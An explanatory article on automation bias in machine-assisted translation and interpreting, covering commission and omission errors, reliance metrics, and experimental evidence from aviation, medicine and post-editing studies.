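# Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Translation and Interpreting

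## How machine suggestions reach translators and interpreters, and what counts as automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself, and so to make errors one would otherwise avoid. Researchers first studied it in aviation and healthcare, which have relied on automated aids for decades. It now matters in practice to translators and interpreters too, because much of their work begins with machine output on a screen, such as a draft translation, a live caption or a single term. Most of this output is right, and part of the professional's job is to notice the errors.

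Translators work in writing and interpreters in speech, which matters for automation bias mainly because translators have more time to check the machine's suggestions. A translator can reread a sentence, look something up and come back to it the next morning, while an interpreter has to keep talking. Clients pay these professionals to find the machine's mistakes, but professionals are a tiny minority of the people who use the technology. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not professional translators.

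### One term in a written translation

In an invented example, an English contract contains the word "consideration". In common law, consideration is what each party gives in return for the other's promise, and a standard French equivalent is *contrepartie*. The French word *considération* looks right at a glance, but it is wrong in the contract because it usually means esteem or attention.

A translator opens an English contract in software that splits the text into segments, usually sentences, and shows each one beside a space for the French translation. A machine translation system fills that space with a draft. A translation memory, a database of sentences that people have translated before, offers any that resemble the new one. A side panel shows matching entries from the termbase, a database of approved terms and their equivalents in other languages. These sources may disagree. For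 example, the draft may translate "consideration" as *considération* while the termbase gives *contrepartie*.

Post-editing means correcting the machine's draft to produce the final text, whereas revision means checking and correcting another person's translation. In post-editing, a wrong word in the draft stays there unless the translator changes it, while a termbase entry has no effect until the translator looks at it and uses it. Some software adds quality estimation, in which a model predicts how good the draft is or where its errors are, without using a reference translation. The result may appear as error highlights, which are coloured marks on the words the model predicts are wrong. A highlight on *considération* would draw the translator's attention to the word, and the lack of one might draw attention away from it.

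Translators are well placed to check machine suggestions. Carpuat and colleagues describe professionals as having training in translation, often a specialisation such as law or medicine, and close knowledge of both languages and cultures. They usually also have a translation brief, the client's instructions about the purpose of the text and its readers. A translator who doubts *considération* can therefore settle the matter in a minute or two, or ask the client. A reviser may read the text afterwards. How many doubtful terms the translator checks depends on the deadline and the pay.

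### The same term in interpreting

In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is talking, usually from a soundproof booth and a few seconds behind. Consecutive interpreters wait for the speaker to pause, then interpret the passage from notes. Dialogue interpreters work turn by turn between people in conversation, such as a doctor and a patient.

The software on the interpreter's screen is called a computer-assisted interpreting (CAI) tool. *Machine and Computer-assisted Interpreting* (Lu and Fantinuoli, 2025) traces these tools to the 2000s, when interpreters used them only to prepare, by compiling glossaries, extracting terms from documents and memorising the terms with flashcards. Newer tools also use speech recognition to turn the speaker's words into text during the speech. They either show that text as running captions or pick out names, numbers and specialised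 terms, the items that most often cause interpreters trouble. In studies that Lu and Fantinuoli review, interpreters rendered these items more accurately with such a tool.

Suppose that a speaker at a law conference says "consideration". The interpreter may have entered *contrepartie* in a glossary days earlier, with as much time to check it as the translator had. During the conference, speech recognition software transcribes the microphone signal, and the tool searches the text for terms and displays an equivalent, either from the glossary or generated on the spot by an AI model. The software can transcribe the word wrongly, and the tool can show the wrong equivalent or none at all. Each step also adds to the latency, the delay between a word being spoken and the tool's suggestion appearing. Lu and Fantinuoli list latency and an excess of suggestions among the things that still hinder interpreters.

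If a suggested term arrives in time, the interpreter has perhaps a second or two to judge it while finishing one clause aloud and listening to the next. There is no time to look it up. Simultaneous interpreters usually work in pairs, so a colleague may notice the problem and write down a correction, but nobody revises the sentence afterwards because the audience has already heard it.

Consecutive and dialogue interpreters have more opportunity to check a suggestion, since they can look at the screen during a pause or ask the speaker what a word meant. Lu and Fantinuoli point out that there is little research on tools for these settings. Most research on CAI tools in any setting comes from experiments with students.

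### Commission, omission and sensible reliance

Automation bias, as the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues formally defined it, means using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes this definition. Automation bias produces two sorts of error. Skitka describes them in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, in terms that apply easily to translation and interpreting.

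A commission error is made by following a wrong machine suggestion, either without verifying it or despite evidence against it. The translator who leaves *considération* in the contract makes one, as does the interpreter who says "fifteen million" because the screen shows 15, although the speaker said fifty. An omission error is made by failing to notice or act because the machine gave no prompt. An interpreter who has come to expect figures on the screen makes one by dropping a figure that never appears there, and a translator makes one by passing a faulty sentence because no highlight marked it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, confirms that imperfect aids lead to both kinds of error.

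The word "omission" has three meanings here. A tool omission is a term, name or number that the software should have displayed but did not. It leads to an omission error only if the user also misses the item. Translators also speak of an omission when part of the source text is missing from the translation. If a machine draft leaves out the word "not" and the translator lets it stand, the translation contains an omission, but the translator has made a commission error by following a wrong suggestion.

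It can still be rational to rely on a tool. Skitka observes that automated aids are generally accurate and attributes the problem to using them indiscriminately. In one experiment in the report, 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated flight, half of them with an aid that announced events. The experimenters told all the students with the aid that it could fail and that the other instruments could not. These students responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without the aid. But they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 0.2. The aid improved performance overall but worsened it when the aid failed, and anyone looking only at the total would have seen only the improvement.

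Accepting a term from a reliable source without looking it up is not in itself automation bias. Checking takes effort, and with a tool that is right 19 times out of 20, most of that effort goes into confirming correct answers. A person shows automation bias when they accept an error that they had the knowledge or evidence to avoid, and would have avoided when working alone. A translator who has never met the legal sense of "consideration" might well have written *considération* unaided, in which case the contract would have been wrong even without the tool.

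Bias in this sense also differs from trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, separate from any feeling about the machine, and notes that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A translator can strongly dislike machine translation and still miss its errors late in the working day. People also make the opposite mistake, rejecting good output because the system once failed or because they overrate their own ability. Carpuat and colleagues list under-use of machine translation as a problem alongside over-trust in it.

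### Why acceptance rates mislead

Each time a suggestion appears, it is either right or wrong, and the professional either accepts it or rejects it.

| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Correct term, usually with time saved | Commission error |
| **Rejected** | Help lost, and possibly a new error | Machine error caught |

Two rates follow from the table, one for each column:

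Over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

Under-reliance rate = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the same logic to AI-assisted writing. Participants judged five drafts, three of which contained errors. Accepting a draft with errors counted as over-reliance, and rejecting an error-free one as under-reliance.

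In a hypothetical case, a translator receives 200 suggested terms, of which 190 are right and 10 are wrong. The translator accepts 184 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The over-reliance rate is 6 ÷ 10, so 60% of the tool's errors end up in the finished text. The under-reliance rate is 6 ÷ 190, or about 3%. The over-reliance is not visible in the overall acceptance rate, which is 190 ÷ 200, or 95%. That rate equals the tool's accuracy, so it looks like ideal calibration.

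Other translators could reach the same 95% with quite different results:

| | Right terms accepted (of 190) | Wrong terms accepted (of 10) | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgement | 190 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| The translator above | 184 | 6 | 95% | 60% | 3% |
| Worst case | 180 | 10 | 95% | 100% | 5% |

An acceptance rate alone therefore cannot reveal automation bias. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove this generally for yes-or-no decisions. If a tool is 70% accurate and a user accepts 70% of its advice, the final decisions can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which advice the user accepts. The range narrows as the tool improves, but the remaining errors may be serious.

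The usual rules of thumb do not help much here. There is no agreed normal rate of acceptance, as Figliè, Caputo and colleagues note in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in manufacturing. One yardstick they report calls reliance excessive when acceptance exceeds the system's accuracy. For the invented translator the two are equal. Another asks whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, and this translator accepted 60% of the wrong ones and 97% of the right ones. Both yardsticks clear someone who let through six errors out of ten. (The translator did show some judgement. A person who accepted 95% of the terms at random would have let through nine or ten.)

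The over-reliance rate has weaknesses too. Here it is based on only ten wrong terms, so accepting one more would raise it from 60% to 70%. With a tool that is 99% accurate, a text with 200 terms would contain two wrong suggestions, and the rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This is one reason researchers use planted errors, which they insert themselves to see whether participants catch them. Planting gives them enough wrong suggestions to calculate a useful rate, but the tool then errs more often, or in other ways, than the one people use at work.

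The rate also leaves out what the person would have done alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found researchers divided on this point. Under what they call the traditional view, a case counts as over-reliance if the user's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. Under a newer view it does not, because the advice changed nothing. They also give a formula for over-reliance that differs from the one above. It divides the number of correct first answers that users changed to wrong ones because of the advice by the number of cases in which the user and the machine at first disagreed. Two studies can therefore both report 30% "over-reliance" but measure different things.

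If the hypothetical translator would have found four of the six missed terms unaided, then four of the errors are automation bias in the strict sense and two are gaps in knowledge. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs evidence of unaided work. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. That method suits a quiz better than post-editing, where translators work from the machine's draft from the start. The alternative is to compare assisted work with work by people, or on texts, that get no machine help. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports such a comparison. Correct alerts from the prescribing software cut errors by 58.8%, incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%, and when the software gave no alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software.

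Reliance on suggestions is harder to measure in language work than in yes-or-no tasks. A translator who rejects a correct term may replace it with an equally good synonym and lose only a little time. Someone also has to decide which suggestions were wrong, and competent translators disagree about that. Raees and Papangelis make a similar point about generative AI in general, noting that researchers built most of these measures for tasks with a single correct answer.

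Omission errors do not appear in the two-by-two table, because where the tool shows nothing there is nothing to accept or reject. Measuring them requires a second pair of measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of displayed items that are right, and recall is the share of needed items that are displayed and right. If the invented text contained 210 specialised terms and the tool offered something for only 200 of them, 190 of them correctly, its precision would be 95% (190 ÷ 200) and its recall about 90% (190 ÷ 210). Acceptance figures don't measure whether the translator handles the ten terms the tool omitted as well as they would have without a tool.

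### Meaningful control

Schoeffer and colleagues define a human-in-the-loop as a person who retains the power to override the machine's recommendations. The invented translator used that power ten times, rejecting four wrong terms and six right ones. If the translator replaced each wrong term with a right one and each right term with a wrong one, the finished text has 188 correct terms out of 200, or 94%, one point below the tool's score with nobody checking it. If the translator instead replaced all six right terms with good synonyms, the figure rises to 97%. The power to override therefore does not ensure what Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity, a result better than it would have been without the human.

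Meaningful control requires more than that power. A professional must be able to see where a suggestion came from, have the time and information to judge it, be able to replace it, and catch more errors as a result. When translating "consideration", for example, a translator needs to know whether *considération* came from the client's termbase or a language model, and needs the source sentence, a minute to think, and a text field that accepts a correction. An interpreter in the booth may have a clear label and be completely free to say something else, but lack the time to judge the suggestion.

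Showing that a feature helps translators catch more errors is demanding, because it requires a test that includes wrong suggestions. For example, translators may all like a provenance label, which marks whether a term came from an approved termbase or an AI model. But if they still accept six out of ten wrong terms, the label has given them more information without giving them more control.

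## What experiments in aviation, medicine and AI assistance found

Most evidence on automation bias comes from flight simulators and from tests with doctors. Errors are easier to count in a flight simulator than in translation.

### Flight simulators and medical advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the founding experiments, a simulated flight with 80 students. The students' most demanding task was to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. Half of them used an automated aid, which failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

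The students with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of these six instructions, or 65%, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. Each time, the gauges and the map on the same screen contradicted the aid, and the students knew that the gauges and the map were accurate.

According to Skitka's report to NASA, the aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated 81% on average. They underrated the aid and still followed most of its errors, so excessive trust does not explain why they followed them. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

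The unaided students outperformed the aided ones on the events for which the aid gave no signal, but not on all 100 events combined. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that the unaided students did better without mentioning this limit.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have justified doing so. This test had no unaided group. In a separate experiment that did, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists.

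In medicine, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies and pooled the results of four trials, in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. According to Kate Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), participants in these trials who received wrong advice erred in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), and those who worked without the software erred in 172 of 407 (42%). So most of these errors would probably have happened anyway, and the software added about 12 percentage points. In other experiments that Goddard cites, researchers recorded each answer before and after the advice, and participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7% to 11% of cases.

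These figures are lower than the 65% in the flight simulator, but they measure different things. The 65% is a share of only the events with a wrong instruction, on a task that the students could do almost perfectly without help. The 7% to 11% is a share of all cases, including those where the advice was right and those where the doctor was wrong from the start.

### Attention and the cost of checking

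Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review, explain automation bias mainly through attention. Someone with several tasks has to divide their attention. If a reliable aid covers one task, the person looks at the underlying information for that task less often, or looks at it without taking it in. This does no harm while the aid is right, and the longer it stays right, the less necessary checking seems. When the aid errs, the person has not taken in the information that would reveal the error. The flight simulator experiment fits this account well. The students could have caught a wrong instruction by glancing at the gauges, but they were busy with the joystick.

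The account works less well for people doing a single task. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the literature and found automation bias in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis rather than monitoring, and when the advice was complicated to check. Lyell and Coiera argue that the bias depends on cognitive load, the amount of mental work a decision requires. To verify a diagnosis, a doctor has to find the relevant facts, keep them in mind and weigh them against each other. The more facts there are, the more work the doctor saves by accepting the suggestion.

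The effect can be strong even without a competing task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. To check a suggestion, a radiologist has to read the image again from scratch, so checking repeats the work that the suggestion was supposed to save.

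The evidence for Lyell and Coiera's view has gaps. They note that few of the studies they found measured the bias against a control group. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and other colleagues varied the difficulty of the task and interrupted participants. Neither change affected the bias, though both should have made it worse if mental load were the whole explanation.

Neither account fully explains commission errors. Goddard cites later work by Skitka and colleagues that traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to a belief that the machine's judgement was better. Someone with this belief can see the contradicting evidence and still follow the machine.

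### Why people miss rare errors

Both accounts predict that people will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Suppose checking a suggestion takes 20 seconds. A translator who checks every suggestion will find an error about every 3 minutes if one in ten is wrong, but only about every 33 minutes if one in a hundred is wrong. Rarer errors also give the translator fewer reminders that the tool can fail.

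Experiments on monitoring broadly support this. In studies that Parasuraman and Manzey review, people detected fewer failures when the automation was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. Goddard cites an aviation experiment suggesting that people become more vigilant and perform better once an aid's reliability falls below about 70%. In another experiment she cites, participants who saw errors throughout the session relied on the automation less than those who saw them only at the beginning or the end.

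It does not follow that better models will lead to worse translations. The errors left in a text depend on two rates:

Errors remaining per 100 suggestions = wrong suggestions per 100 × over-reliance rate

In an invented case, a tool gets 10 terms in every 100 wrong and the translator misses half of these errors, which leaves five. A better tool gets one term in 100 wrong, and the translator, who now rarely checks, misses 90% of the errors, which leaves an average of 0.9 per 100 terms. The over-reliance rate has risen from 50% to 90%, but the text has far fewer errors. Any tool that gets fewer than five terms per 100 wrong would leave fewer errors, even if nobody checked its output, than the first tool did with checking.

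The translator contributes less with the second tool, catching only one error per 1,000 terms, compared with five per 100 with the first. A client who pays for human checking would then get very little for the money. The calculation also treats all errors as equal. If the better model's remaining errors are plausible, such as a legal term that reads naturally but means something else, they could do more damage than you would expect from their number.

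Most experiments use tools that make errors far more often than this. Dratsch's fictitious product, for example, was wrong in 30% of the later cases. Such experiments may therefore understate the share of errors people miss when a tool is nearly always right. They also last about an hour, which is too short to reproduce the habits of someone who has used a tool every day for a year.

### Expertise, accountability, training and time pressure

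Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly without a wrong suggestion and 45.5% with one, which was still more than twice the novices' rate under wrong suggestions. Goddard describes a study in which doctors changed their diagnosis in 24% of the cases where a decision-support system disagreed with them. Experienced doctors did so slightly less often, and doctors who were confident in their first diagnosis did so significantly less often. This suggests that subject knowledge may protect translators more than years in the profession, since a legal translator is more likely to have a firm opinion about how to translate "consideration" before seeing the machine's version.

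The results on accountability conflict. Goddard reports that students made fewer errors when Skitka and colleagues held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried a similar approach with airline pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. This was an after-the-fact comparison, though, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The pilots' accounts of their checking were also unreliable, since they tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. A translator's claim to have checked every term may be unreliable too.

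Skitka's report also describes a test of four simple remedies. In this test, 144 students worked in the same flight simulator, half of the crews with one person and half with two. Some students learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, others learned only that they must verify the aid's instructions, and a control group learned that they could verify them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

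Students who received the lesson about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 in the control group. The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and the second crew member had no significant effect, and none of the measures reduced omission errors. More practical training may work better. Goddard cites an experiment in which trainees who had experienced rare failures of the automation checked its advice more afterwards.

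Some experiments suggest that time pressure increases automation bias. In aviation studies that Goddard reviews, people under time pressure cross-checked less, searched for less information and made less accurate diagnoses. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites similar findings for medicine, along with stronger bias in ambiguous cases and when the interface encourages people to accept suggestions by default. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Goddard planned to test the effect of time pressure on family doctors but dropped that part of the experiment because too few took part.

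### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If reminders don't work, a designer can change the order of events so that people have to think before they accept the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing functions. They analysed answers from 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

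In two of the designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation that listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared possible replacements. One of these designs also stated the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. Three other designs used cognitive forcing. Participants either decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. For comparison, some participants had no AI. The results for picking the ingredient were:

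| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance without lowering the overall score, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Over-reliance also fell less for the whole decision (ingredient and replacement together), from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

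Such results don't establish that professionals should decide first, although people sometimes cite them as a reason to. Only one of the three forcing designs had participants decide first, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three. The participants were online workers judging carbohydrates, who have little in common with professionals working in their own field. Those who most liked and trusted the system they used tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a user survey could easily favour the wrong design. The benefit of forcing was larger for people who enjoy mental effort.

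Participants who saw the confidence statement did no better than those who saw only the explanation, even though the statement appeared precisely when the AI was uncertain. Participants could have caught the errors by noticing that the explanation's list of recognised ingredients lacked the one that mattered, but few did.

Other research on explanations has had mixed results. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This fits Lyell and Coiera's argument. An explanation that leads straight to the evidence makes checking easier, while a long justification gives the user more to check.

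### Language models as the aid

The evidence so far shows that automation bias persists with language models, but not that they make it worse. In a randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, doctors with a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. The older aids gave short instructions or alerts, whereas language models answer in fluent prose and can generate arguments for their answers. This might plausibly make their errors more persuasive, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

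A second medical experiment measured confidence as well as accuracy. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that Ong and colleagues had clinicians work through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, the clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. Discussing a text with a chatbot may likewise make a translator surer of it without good reason.

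In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers and recorded how 77 participants used the model to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), participants who relied on the model heavily often skipped reading the task properly and copied whole paragraphs, while those who relied on it less read the task carefully and moved through the material in finer detail. Some of the heavy users hesitated over the misinformation before accepting it. They may have noticed that something was wrong but lacked the time, knowledge or motivation to pursue it.

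### When people give up on the machine

Other experiments have found almost the opposite of automation bias. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed some participants a statistical model's forecasts, including its mistakes. These participants were then less willing to use the model than those who had not seen its forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In a later paper, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, as post-editors can adjust every sentence of a machine translation.

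How far trust falls depends on the pattern of errors. In research that Goddard reviews, operators stopped using an automated system after continuous faults, even for work it did easily, while isolated faults caused no significant loss of trust. Distrust of one function also spread to other functions of the same component. *Trusting the Tool* adds that false alarms are a common reason for abandoning automation. A translator who sees several pointless error highlights in a row may stop looking at any highlights, including the correct ones.

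Aversion and automation bias can coexist because aversion depends on errors that people notice. A translator may avoid a tool for months after one absurd mistranslation, yet keep trusting it after many plausible ones that went unnoticed. Aversion also mostly affects whether people use a tool at all. Many translators and interpreters do not have that choice, so they may dislike a tool and still miss its errors.

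### How the conditions differ for translators and interpreters

A translator can check the draft against the source sentence, much as participants in the simulator could check the gauges. The source stays on screen beside the draft, and a second look usually reveals a wrong number or a missing "not". A wrong term takes more work to catch, because nothing in the sentence proves that *considération* is a mistake. A translator who does not already know has to consult a termbase or a legal dictionary. If the effort of checking drives the bias, wrong terms should survive post-editing more often than wrong numbers. Checking every sentence thoroughly is close to translating it again, so the translator is in much the same position as the radiologist with a suggested rating.

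A simultaneous interpreter has to check the AI's output against the speaker's voice, which is gone within a second or two, while constantly handling the kind of competing tasks that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. An interpreter who notices a mistake can correct it aloud, but doing so puts them further behind the speaker.

Deciding first would also work differently for translators and interpreters. A translator could choose a term before looking at the machine's suggestion, but that would take up some of the time the draft was meant to save. The tool's latency may force an interpreter to decide first anyway, because the interpreter hears the word before the suggestion appears on screen. But the interpreter has to compare the two answers in the middle of a sentence, while participants in Buçinca's experiment could stop to do so.

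## Written translation: which machine errors stay in, and what wording is carried over

Translation students who post-edit a machine's draft miss about half of its errors. The figure comes from small experiments, but it has recurred with systems more than five years apart. Post-editors also keep much of the draft's wording where it is correct.

### How many errors post-editors miss

Volkart, Girletti and colleagues (2022), in *Source or Target First?*, asked 20 master's students in Geneva to post-edit a French or Italian translation of an English news article of about 540 words. DeepL, a commercial machine translation system, had produced the translations in February 2020. A translation professor for each language identified the errors, 52 in the French and 42 in the Italian. The students knew some theory of post-editing but had little or no practice. They could look up anything online but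 could not use another machine translation. On average, they corrected 50% of the identified errors.

The over-reliance rate is therefore about 50%, but not all of it is automation bias in the strict sense. Nobody translated the article without a draft for comparison, and the students might have made some of the same errors on their own. The professors also marked the draft as they would a student's translation, and with only one professor per language, some of the "errors" may be matters of taste.

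The experiment mainly tested whether it helps to read the source first. For half of the text, the screen showed each source segment and hid the machine draft until the student clicked a button. For the other half, it showed the draft and hid the source. When the source came first, students spent an average of 4.2 seconds on it before opening the draft, which is about how long it takes to read a segment. When the draft came first, they took 57.8 seconds to open the source. Screen recordings showed that most of them were already looking things up or editing by then, and some finished the segment before checking the English source.

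Someone who works like this can polish a sentence but cannot notice that the machine has left out a "not". The students corrected 50.5% of the errors when the source came first and 50.0% when it did not, although you would expect seeing the source first to help. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 7. They made slightly more optional changes when they saw the source first, about 5 per 100 words instead of 4. Buçinca and colleagues found that obstacles of this kind, such as having to click to see the AI's suggestion, reduced over-reliance in choices about food. The obstacle in Geneva had no clear effect on error correction, but it only required students to read the source before clicking, not to translate it.

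Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, ran a similar experiment with drafts from GPT-5, a language model released in 2025. The model translated a 594-word British newspaper editorial into French twice. One prompt simply asked for a translation. The other asked for varied vocabulary and syntax, and for natural French instead of calques, phrases that copy the structure of the English. Six students post-edited the plain draft and six the idiomatic one. Two experienced post-editors marked the errors in both drafts and classified the students' changes. Averaged over the two, the results were:

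| | Plain draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Errors left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Errors fully corrected | 30.6% | 15.2% |
| Errors left or introduced, per finished text | about 27 | about 22 |

The students missed a much larger share of the errors in the idiomatic draft. The editorial mentioned a war that had "horrified European populations". The idiomatic draft translated this as deeply shocking *les opinions publiques* (public opinion), omitting "European", and three of the six students did not restore the word. The French reads well without it, so only a comparison with the English would reveal the omission.

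The finished texts based on the idiomatic draft nevertheless had fewer errors. The draft had fewer to begin with, and the students who worked on it changed less and introduced fewer errors of their own. A finished text can therefore have fewer errors even when the over-reliance rate is higher, as in the calculation about rare errors in the previous section. These counts ignore severity, though, and the annotators considered some of the idiomatic draft's errors more serious.

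With six students per draft, a few careless students could account for part of the difference. One student missed 26% of the errors in the plain draft and another 81%, depending on the annotator. But the average for the plain draft is close to what Volkart and colleagues found with DeepL in 2020, and not far from what a later trial of error highlights found, where post-editors without highlights fixed 62.5% of planted errors.

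Scourneau and De Faria Pires's experiment suggests that errors are harder to find in fluent text, and newer systems generally produce more fluent text. But both drafts in the experiment came from the same model, so it does not show that people miss more errors with newer systems than with older ones.

### Terms and subject knowledge

Even a translator who reads carefully can miss errors in specialised terms without knowing the field. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who post-edited French translations of abstracts about natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. One group was made up of 16 researchers in the field, and the other of only four people from a mixed pool of translators, linguists, students and teachers of translation. The neural systems DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's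 eTranslation produced the drafts.

For the 24 abstracts that both translators and researchers edited, annotators recorded what happened to each error. The translators left 131 of 358 errors untouched (37%), and the researchers left 68 of 353 (19%). The drafts contained between 4.5 and 8.1 terminology errors per abstract, depending on the system. The translators' finished versions had 2.6 and the researchers' had 1.6.

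The researchers had a large advantage because Minder and colleagues encouraged them to edit the abstracts of their own papers. They knew exactly what the English meant, and probably which French terms their colleagues used. The other group had only four people, so the difference is weak evidence about translators in general, but it fits the finding from medicine that doctors who are confident in their own diagnosis are less likely to change it on a machine's advice.

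As in Geneva, nobody translated the texts without a draft, so the counts combine automation bias with gaps in knowledge.

In these abstracts, the post-editors dealt with wrong terms slightly better than with other errors. Terminology accounted for 36% to 46% of the errors in the drafts but only 29% to 32% of those in the finished texts. If terms were harder to check than other parts of a sentence, its share should have risen. The post-editors may have looked harder at terms, which they tended to rate as the more serious problem. However, the other errors include grammar and style, so the figures do not show whether wrong terms survive more often than wrong numbers.

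### Whether it matters that a machine wrote the draft

People also miss errors when they revise a colleague's translation. If they miss as many as they do in machine output, the main cause may be the difficulty of checking any finished text. Researchers can test this by giving people the same translation and telling some that a machine produced it and others that a person did.

In *Do translator trainees trust machine translation?*, Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues (2019) gave 47 master's students in Bologna the same English translation of two Italian course descriptions, one for chemistry and one for pharmacy. A neural system of the time had produced the translation. The researchers told 23 students that it was machine output to post-edit, and the other 24 that it was a human translation to revise. The text had 60 short sentences. Three evaluators judged each one, and the researchers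 then made a few changes so that half of the sentences were correct and half contained errors. The students had a termbase and instructions to deliver a publishable text but keep as much of the translation as possible.

Scansani and colleagues measured how fast the students worked and how much they changed. Their statistical model gave these estimates of the amount of editing, roughly in edits per 100 words:

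| | Told that a person translated it | Told that a machine translated it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Sentences with errors | 25.4 | 23.6 |

The students changed faulty sentences far more than correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The label had no significant effect on the amount of editing (p = 0.6) or on speed (p = 0.44). The post-editors changed correct sentences slightly more and faulty ones slightly less, which would mean worse editing if the difference were real, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

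The editing figures count all changes, whether or not they correct an error. A student who needlessly rewrites a sentence gets a higher figure than one who only adds a missing plural. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups edited about the same amount, but they may have missed different errors.

Scansani and colleagues looked more closely at sentences in which the two groups' editing differed most. One read "Haloalkane reactions (metal reaction, elimination reaction)". The termbase gave "alkyl halides" instead of "haloalkane", and "reaction" should have been plural throughout. Of the students who thought they were revising a person's work, 58.3% (14 of 24) fixed both problems, compared with 34.8% (8 of 23) of those who thought they were post-editing.

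This sentence is weak evidence that a machine label makes people careless, because the researchers chose it for the large difference between the groups. Even if the label had no effect, a difference this large would occur in any given sentence more than one time in ten, so you would expect at least three among the 30 faulty sentences, some of them favouring the post-editors. More editing was also not always better: another of the selected sentences lacked only the word "examination", yet 54% of the revisers made other edits throughout it. The "haloalkane" result would count as evidence only if it reappeared in a new experiment designed to test it.

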